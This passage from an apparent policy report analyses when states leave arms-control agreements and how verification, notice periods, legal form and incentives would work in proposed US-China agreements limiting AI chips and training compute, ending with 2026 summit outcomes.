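b(r − n) > v + L

- b is what the state gains each month that it ignores the limits before its rival has responded
- r is the number of months its rival needs to respond
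- n is the number of months' notice the state honours before it stops complying
- v is the value to the state of its rival's restraint, which it loses by leaving
- L is the cost that the agreement's legal form adds to leaving, such as damage to its reputation

The left side measures the state's head start. The rival can begin preparing as soon as it receives notice, so each month of notice that the state honours shortens the head start by a month. The table starts from b = 2, r = 6, n = 0, v = 8 and L = 1, and changes one of these values at a time.

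| Case | Gain from leaving | Cost of leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2 × 6 = 12 | 8 + 1 = 9 | Leaves |
| Three months' honoured notice | 2 × (6 − 3) = 6 | 9 | Stays |
| Rival responds in four months | 2 × 4 = 8 | 9 | Stays |
| Legal cost rises to 5 | 12 | 8 + 5 = 13 | Stays |

If the other values don't change, the legal cost would have to rise above 4, more than four times its starting value, to keep the state in the agreement. That would be a large increase if legal costs are as modest as the damage from withdrawal that Schmidt measured. With no extra legal cost, the state also stays in if the head start is shorter than four and a half months.

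The other side could also offer more. If it raised the value of its restraint above 11, the state would stay despite the six-month head start. Coe and Vaynman similarly find, in a model where the rival can adjust its offers, that two states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed nothing of military value, even when one could arm quickly and the other responded slowly. With good enough monitoring, the slow side would be no worse off militarily than without an agreement, and both would save the cost of arming.

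Notice helps only if the state honours it. Russia suspended New START without giving the treaty's three months' notice, so n was effectively zero, whether or not the suspension was lawful. In the example, a state that skips three months' notice lengthens its head start by three months, which is worth 6. To deter it from leaving at once, the total legal penalty for leaving without notice must still exceed 4, as it would if the agreement had no notice clause. A notice clause therefore does not replace a penalty for leaving, but it helps if breaking the clause itself carries a penalty, or if the state needs months of visible preparation to exploit its freedom.

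Governments are also most likely to observe a notice period when they are in no hurry to leave, as when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. A state loses little by waiting if it would gain little from each extra month outside the agreement, but then its rival also has less need of the warning.

Russia lost less by suspending the treaty than a state loses by leaving in the example. Russia promised to stay within the central limits and the United States did the same, so Russia kept most of v. It lost inspections and data on American forces, which its own satellites could partly replace, and it accepted whatever legal consequences the suspension had. Even a small benefit, such as keeping inspectors away or gaining some leverage over the United States, could have outweighed these losses.

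### Secret violation

A state that violates an agreement secretly gives no notice, and its rival starts to respond only after detecting the violation. If detection takes d months, the head start lasts d + r months, and the state cheats if

b(d + r) > v + L

With the starting values and a detection delay of three months, the gain from secret cheating rises to 2 × (3 + 6) = 18, twice the cost of 9. If the rival could respond in four months instead of six, the state would not leave openly, because it would gain only 8, but it would still gain 14 by cheating. To deter cheating as well, the rival would have to detect it within about two weeks.

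This version probably understates the temptation because a secret violator keeps benefiting from its rival's restraint until it is caught, as Russia did for years if the American accusation about the INF Treaty is right. It may also overstate the temptation, since a state that must hide its work usually has to work more slowly. If secrecy halved the monthly gain to 1, and the rival took three months to detect the violation and four more to respond, the state would gain only 7, which is less than the cost.

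Inspections shorten the detection delay, but they can also make staying less attractive. Suppose the rival responds in four months, and inspections expose military secrets, which reduces the value of staying for the inspected state from 8 to 4. The state's loss from leaving then falls from 9 to 5. Because it would gain 8 by leaving openly, inspections intended to prevent secret cheating would cause it to leave. Negotiators can avoid this result with less revealing inspections, as they did for the INF Treaty, or with better satellites.

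### Uncertainty, domestic politics and linkage

The inequality assumes that the state knows every value, but governments have to guess. A state that believes its rival needs six months to respond may leave the agreement when the rival needs only four, leaving both worse off. The rival could prevent this mistake by demonstrating how fast it can respond, but doing so may reveal its military secrets.

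Governments also learn as an agreement goes on, so their estimate of v can change even when the agreement's terms and legal form do not. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement that favours one party, although neither knows which when they join. They find out as disputes arise, and either can leave at any time. A party may stay at first because it hopes to be the favoured one, then leave when it discovers that it isn't.

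Domestic politics can change the values more abruptly. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, by Buisseret and Bernhardt, models negotiations in which one government may lose office to a successor that might not honour the deal. Suppose the rival can respond in four months, and a new American president values the rival's restraint at 5 instead of 8. The loss from leaving falls from 9 to 6, and the United States leaves although its rival has done nothing different. The Iran deal ended in roughly this way. Electoral turnover explains little about Putin's decisions in 2023, but Russia had reason to consider it when judging how long an American commitment would last.

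For New START, the most important factor these models omit is linkage, the use of one agreement as leverage in another dispute. If Russia hoped to weaken American support for Ukraine, as its terms for returning to the treaty suggest, it had a reason to suspend the treaty even if it expected no military advantage over the United States. A faster American military response would not have removed that reason, because it did not depend on winning a race to build weapons.

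Linkage can also give a state more reason to stay in an agreement, if leaving would mean losing trade, investment or cooperation on other subjects. By February 2023, Russia had already lost much of this because of the war in Ukraine.

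## Verification, exit terms and legal form in proposed AI agreements

Researchers published several detailed plans for international limits on AI in 2025 and 2026. Most centre on the United States and China, and most would work by controlling AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run advanced models. The plans share much of their approach to verification but differ more on what should happen when a government wants to leave and whether rivals need a treaty at all.

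### The main proposals

The fullest text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. The ban would rule out training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

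Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because they let developers do more with the same chips.

Scher and colleagues wrote the draft as a binding treaty, with articles modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. If the council called for an inspection, a party would have to admit inspectors to the suspected site within 24 hours. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory, so inspections would be least reliable in the two countries that matter most.

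The exit terms are much stricter than New START's. A party could withdraw on the usual ground of extraordinary events, but it would have to give twelve months' notice. During those months it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or disable them permanently. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

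A government that leaves an agreement in order to build superintelligence has little reason to disable its data centres first. Russia did not wait out three months' notice when it suspended New START. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The rule might still warn the other parties early, because a departing state that kept its chips running would break the agreement months before its notice expired.

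*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on deterrence instead. They argue that if a state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and tampering and in the extreme by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think it can stabilise relations without long treaty negotiations as long as every government understands the situation. In their view, a treaty without verification would be "toothless", and states would break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

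They still see some use for agreements. The threat of sabotage gives a government leverage to demand inspections. They also favour formal understandings against fortifying data centres, similar to the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences. The United States lawfully left that treaty after thirty years, so such an understanding would need exit terms too. Deterrence also requires good information about what a rival is doing, because without it a government could attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

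Two long studies examine how to get that information. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covers five kinds of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating development. It concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres after a few years of serious work, but that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a violation could still be detected if one layer failed.

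*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that two governments enter voluntarily and keep only while it benefits both.

| Proposal | Legal form | Verification | Exit terms | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Written as a binding treaty | Chip tracking, monitored data centres, inspections, whistleblowers | Twelve months' notice, large chip clusters surrendered or disabled | Access to permitted AI; sanctions and possible force |
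| Hendrycks and colleagues | Deterrence needs none; some formal understandings | Espionage, and inspections obtained under threat | None | Fear of sabotage |
| Harack and colleagues | Five kinds of agreement | Devices in data centres and a jointly guarded neutral data centre | Affected by where the verification hardware stands | Shared knowledge and resources in some agreements |
| Baker and colleagues | Outside the study's scope | Chip features, external devices, staff and intelligence | Outside the study's scope | Chip access, shared benefits, sanctions |
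| Gan | Voluntary pause | Monitoring that each side pays for | Either side can resume development | Lower risk and lower development costs |

### Verification that protects secrets

Inspecting a data centre could expose trade and military secrets, so AI agreements face the same conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe for arms control. Both verification studies propose to resolve it with computers that report whether a rule was kept and reveal as little else as possible.

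In the system that Harack and colleagues favour, special hardware would record short codes while a data centre runs, which act as fingerprints of the data and programs in use. The inspected state would later supply the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there would check that the data match the fingerprints and test whether the work obeyed the rules, and only the result would leave the building. The inspecting state could keep its tests secret so that the other side can't prepare a model to pass them.

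Part of this is possible now, because some recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without showing the data to each other. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic used the method. Harack thinks the method is probably adequate for commercial models but would not trust it against a determined effort by the United States or China to break it.

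These methods would not remove every danger a government might see in cooperating. A list of data centres is also a list of targets, and Russia complained in 2023 that inspectors could help Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Neither government was attacking the other's bases at the time, however. Harack and colleagues recommend a more practical precaution, which is to build AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment.

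### What would stay visible if a party stopped cooperating

Satellites would keep working after a party suspended an agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that they can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. Smaller sites are harder to identify. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

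The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure applies to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceal a facility with 10,000 H100s and perhaps one with 100,000, though that would be difficult.

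Aircraft could photograph the same buildings in more detail, but a state can close its airspace. Electricity records could reveal a large, steady demand for power, but the monitors would have to get them from the utilities, and cryptocurrency mines use power in a similar way.

Chip supply records would survive in part. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, although the large data centres it has located hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of the remaining owners but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

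New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms supply the high-speed memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the most advanced chip-printing machines. If China stopped cooperating, the United States could probably still learn from these companies which chips they had sold to Chinese buyers. But it would need China's cooperation, or spies, to count the chips China makes for itself. China would have less access to the foreign firms' records, so it would be more exposed to an American exit.

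None of these methods shows what a data centre is computing. Monitors can learn that only through inspectors, devices attached to the network, or features inside the chips, and a government that leaves the agreement can remove or disable all three.

| Method | What it can show | Needs continued consent? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | No | Available now |
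| Aircraft | The same buildings in more detail | Yes, for access to airspace | Available now |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Yes, from utilities | Available where utilities share them |
| Chip supply records | Who bought which chips | Only for chips the state makes itself | Partial records exist |
| Network devices and power sensors | Whether declared computing matches actual use | Yes | Perhaps several months to develop and install |
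| New features inside chips | The most detail about computing | Yes | Several years |
| Inspectors | Equipment and how operators use it | Yes | Soon after agreement |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Legal protection does, leaks do not | Available now |
| National intelligence | Varies | No | Available now |

The development times for the devices and chip features come from Harack and colleagues. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the devices. They list unsolved problems, such as detecting training data designed to fool the checks, and expect that states could get round both kinds of technology until researchers have made substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say the results would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers asylum. A government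 leaving the agreement could withdraw their legal protection at home, but could not be sure that everyone would stay silent.

After February 2023, outsiders could still count Russia's missiles but not check the warheads inside. If a state refused to cooperate with an AI agreement, they could likewise count its large data centres but not check what was running in them. However, a large Russian build-up would have involved visible work on missiles, while a state that already has large data centres could switch them from serving customers to forbidden training without building or moving anything. Satellites would then show the state's capacity but perhaps nothing about the violation.

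Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate with monitoring as presumptive evidence of a violation, as nuclear inspectors have done. But a government may refuse inspectors for reasons other than hiding a violation, as Iraq did in the 1990s. It would be better for an AI agreement to specify what each side may do once monitoring stops, whatever the reason, so that nobody has to prove a hidden violation first.

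### How quickly a party could break out

The amount of training an agreement permits largely determines how hard it is to police. The table below gives the minimum time clusters of different sizes would need to reach two proposed training limits, 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's plan and 10²⁷ FLOP in two other plans that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed. The calculation assumes each H100 chip runs at half its maximum speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

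| Cluster size in H100s | Visible to satellites? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, and difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless concealed | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to distinguish | 23 days | 64 years |
| 100 | No distinctive features | 8 months | 640 years |

A facility too small for satellites to identify could exceed the lower of the two limits within a month, so the MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline for opening a suspected site is less extreme than it sounds. The higher limit is much easier to enforce because only an enormous cluster could exceed it within a year.

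That advantage would shrink over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. They propose restricting research as well as chips mainly for this reason. A ban on research would be harder to verify, because monitors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about thousands of people.

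The same uncertainty affects how much notice a departing party should give. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares notice periods with the time it takes to build a data centre. It puts the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far at about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one at twelve. A four-month notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

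Construction time is a good guide only if the departing state has to build something. If it already has data centres, it can start training on the day it leaves, or earlier if it ignores the notice period. The pace of AI progress is then a better guide. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(n/3.6) over n months.

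| Months | Comparable period | Growth in time horizon | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | New START's notice | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| 4 | Fastest data-centre construction | 2.2-fold | 58 hours |
| 6 | The CTBT's notice | 3.2-fold | 86 hours |
| 12 | The MIRI draft's notice | 10-fold | 272 hours |

The starting point of 27 hours is the longest time horizon METR reported for public models. If both parties kept to their limits throughout the notice period, neither party's horizon would lengthen. The table shows roughly how far a party might get if it stopped complying on the day it gave notice and progress continued at the present pace. The true figure could be lower, because the present pace reflects several companies learning from one another with a growing supply of chips, or higher, if the party had saved up ideas during a pause. A longer time horizon is not in itself a military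 advantage.

A year's notice gives the other parties ample time to prepare if the departing state keeps complying until the notice expires. If that state stops complying sooner, its AI could improve tenfold while the others wait out the year. They therefore need the right to respond as soon as it stops complying.

Gan shows why a pause may become harder to sustain. In the main example, one country is six months ahead. If it stopped alone, its rival would need twelve months to catch up, partly because there would be less and less to learn from the leader. If both pause, their computing power still doubles every six months, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a rival that cheated could catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months.

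The less time the leader has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. If both sides did verified safety research during the pause, cooperation could last 25.5 months. A rival six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months and require about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

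All these periods are shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China halt development from 2035 to 2040. But the periods depend on national payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan assumed, so the direction of the effect is more informative than their exact lengths. An agreement could also lengthen these periods by limiting chip production, as the MIRI draft does. The model leaves out the risk that monitoring exposes military secrets, which would make cooperation harder than the figures suggest.

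A fixed term creates a related problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that developers can use an agreement's last months to prepare for a race if they are confident that governments will not renew it. This preparation is much easier to hide than reopening a submarine's launch tubes.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

AI negotiators can draw on tested tools from nuclear verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) matches several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's practices to possible AI equivalents. A register of chips would correspond to nuclear material accounting, power monitoring to environmental sampling, and controls on chip-making equipment to controls on uranium enrichment. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, makes a similar comparison, mechanism by mechanism.

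The comparison between nuclear arms control and AI works well for chips and the buildings that house them. Chips are expensive, few factories make the best ones, and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity. An inspector can count them, as New START's inspectors counted re-entry vehicles.

Satellite monitoring works badly for the models that chips produce. A trained model is a file, and anyone with access can copy it onto ordinary storage devices that satellites cannot detect. A state that disabled all its chip clusters before leaving, as the MIRI draft requires, could keep a hidden copy of a model and use it again once it had new chips. It would also keep everything its researchers had learned, including training methods. Exit terms for AI can therefore take away a state's ability to run or train large models for a time, but they cannot restore the position before it joined.

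Rules about a model's behaviour are harder still to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms verification depends on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check independently, and finds no equivalent method for predicting whether an AI system will cause harm. A limit on training computation avoids this problem because computation can be counted. But governments care about what a model can do, and training computation becomes a poorer measure of that as methods improve.

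A small violation may also matter more under an AI agreement than under New START, where a few warheads above the cap would hardly have changed the nuclear balance. Scher and colleagues believe that a single successful superintelligence project anywhere could be fatal, so in their view verification has to detect even the first serious violation. Someone who expects AI to improve more gradually can accept looser verification. Much of the disagreement about how strict an agreement must be comes from these different expectations about AI, not from monitoring technology.

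### Incentives to stay

An agreement could reward the parties for staying by sharing the benefits of AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and a model that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues. The two countries agree to monitoring that falls mainly on the United States, and China might receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

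However, a recipient could leave the agreement and keep any model it had been given. The supplier could avoid this by running the model on its own computers and offering access to it. A recipient that left would lose access, which would give it a reason to stay. Baker and colleagues think verification could confirm that customers were getting answers from the promised model. Relying on hosted access would also make the recipient dependent on a rival that could cut it off in an unrelated dispute.

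Chip sales offer a similar incentive. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which also prevents harmless uses. Baker and colleagues argue that if sellers could verify how customers used the chips, Washington could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules. China would then receive new chips only as long as it accepted monitoring.

But the chips already delivered would keep working. Scher and colleagues suggest locks inside new chips that need regular approval from several governments, or switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Their draft requires neither. Such controls would make leaving very damaging for the departing state, but no government would lightly let a rival switch off computers that its economy depended on. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve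 any shutdown, which lowers the risk of abuse but makes it easier for an ally of the departing state to block one. New chips of this kind would take years to become common.

Governments could also start with light obligations and tighten them as trust and technology improve. In the staged plan that Scher and colleagues describe, the United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, begin tracking chips, and start research on verification. They would then set up secure communication channels and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and the full limits would come last.

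AI could advance faster than the stages, and by the last stage there would be more chips to find and less time to respond to cheating. The reply is that governments need the time anyway, because they have not yet built the devices that strict limits would require. This is persuasive if they spend the early stages building and testing those devices, but not if they only issue a declaration and hold more talks.

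The last approach is to prepare a response to exit in advance. The mildest response is for the other side to resume development. If it can restart quickly, this reduces the departing state's head start in the exit inequality. Gan finds that the threat to resume is credible when regaining lost ground is worth the added cost and risk. But for anyone who thinks a race could end in extinction, resuming it would risk the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent.

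This is why the MIRI draft and the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues include harsher threats. But an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, and a government that expects its rival to avoid that risk may leave the agreement anyway. To limit the danger, the MIRI draft makes force a last resort, requires the attacker to state its purpose and its conditions for stopping, and has parties promise not to retaliate. A state that has just left the agreement is unlikely to keep that promise, however. Sanctions and cyberattacks are more believable threats, but they are less certain to stop a project.

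Milder responses would probably work better if they withheld something the departing state still wanted, such as chip supplies or access to models, unlike the data the United States withheld from Russia in 2023.

### The argument over legal form

The only binding international treaty on AI so far is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the convention covers AI systems in general and creates no obligations aimed at the capabilities of general-purpose models. A binding AI treaty is evidently possible, but this one does not restrict the development that the MIRI draft or Plan A would stop.

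Campaigners for stricter limits mostly want new treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists the campaign group PauseAI, the researcher Tolga Bilge, and Miotti and Wasil, who want the United Nations to prohibit dangerous AI. Others cited in the review expect that governments could not ratify and carry out treaties in the short or medium term, and prefer soft law, meaning voluntary codes, standards and resolutions that existing institutions could adopt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses cooperation among financial regulators as a model for sharing information and aligning rules without a formal treaty.

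Ratifying an AI agreement could have three advantages, mostly on the American side. It might make the agreement last longer, though Nyarko's figures are weak evidence of this for arms limits. The Senate vote could show China that American support extends beyond one president. The Senate could also require funding plans and regular compliance reports as a condition of its consent, as it did with reports on New START.

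The most concrete argument for involving Congress concerns funding and reporting. Verification would need years of funding, new devices, and legal powers to put foreign inspectors in privately owned data centres. Scher and colleagues expect their plan to rely on both existing and new legal authorities. Even if the Senate consented to a treaty, Congress would still have to appropriate the money by ordinary law. A statute could also create reporting duties for an executive agreement. The strongest practical reason for involving Congress therefore also supports legislation, which needs only simple majorities if the president signs it and the Senate allows a vote.

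The United States would learn much less from ratification by China, whose legislature, like Russia's, follows the country's leaders. American negotiators would learn more from China's willingness to accept devices in its data centres or to sign terms under which it would lose a lot by leaving.

The main argument for a simpler instrument is that it would be faster. At the doubling rate METR currently estimates, AI time horizons would grow almost sevenfold in the 303 days that New START took to enter into force. Hendrycks and colleagues would avoid this delay by relying on deterrence, and soft-law advocates by using voluntary arrangements. Neither approach requires a legislature to act first, but voluntary codes do not provide strong verification on their own.

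Harack and colleagues argue for putting verification first because states reject some agreements they would otherwise want when they cannot check compliance. They say better verification makes more agreements possible, as it did before the INF Treaty. On this reasoning, research on verification devices and a neutral data centre would be useful whatever form of agreement governments eventually chose.

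The 303-day delay from ratification matters less than it might seem, because governments would need months or years to install the strongest verification anyway, and the Senate could consider a treaty during that time. Governments could also apply a freeze on new large training runs provisionally from signature, as the United States and Russia did with parts of New START. Until the strongest verification was in place, satellites and existing records would give only partial assurance of compliance. If the two sides could not agree on a provisional freeze, an executive agreement might be the quickest way to create a binding one, with legislation to follow.

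### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China are still far from any of these designs. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders did agree to open a channel for AI safety. The White House also said that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Washington had also announced a regular dialogue on the subject.

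The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the official Chinese account stated a general aim of the two countries keeping AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition.

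The most specific commitment was oral. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

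| Subject | Date | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety channel and dialogue | September | Announced by the US government |
| Keeping AI under human control | November | Official Chinese account |
| Joint guardrails | November | Trump's remarks, without details |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | November | Bessent's interview, absent from the written statements |

The announced channel resembles the secure communications in the second stage of the MIRI plan, but the two countries have not announced the first stage's chip tracking and joint declaration. An understanding about the role of humans in military decisions would be among the hardest to verify, since Harack and colleagues expect governments to resist detailed checks on weapons. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, moving away from using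 chip sales as a reward for compliance.
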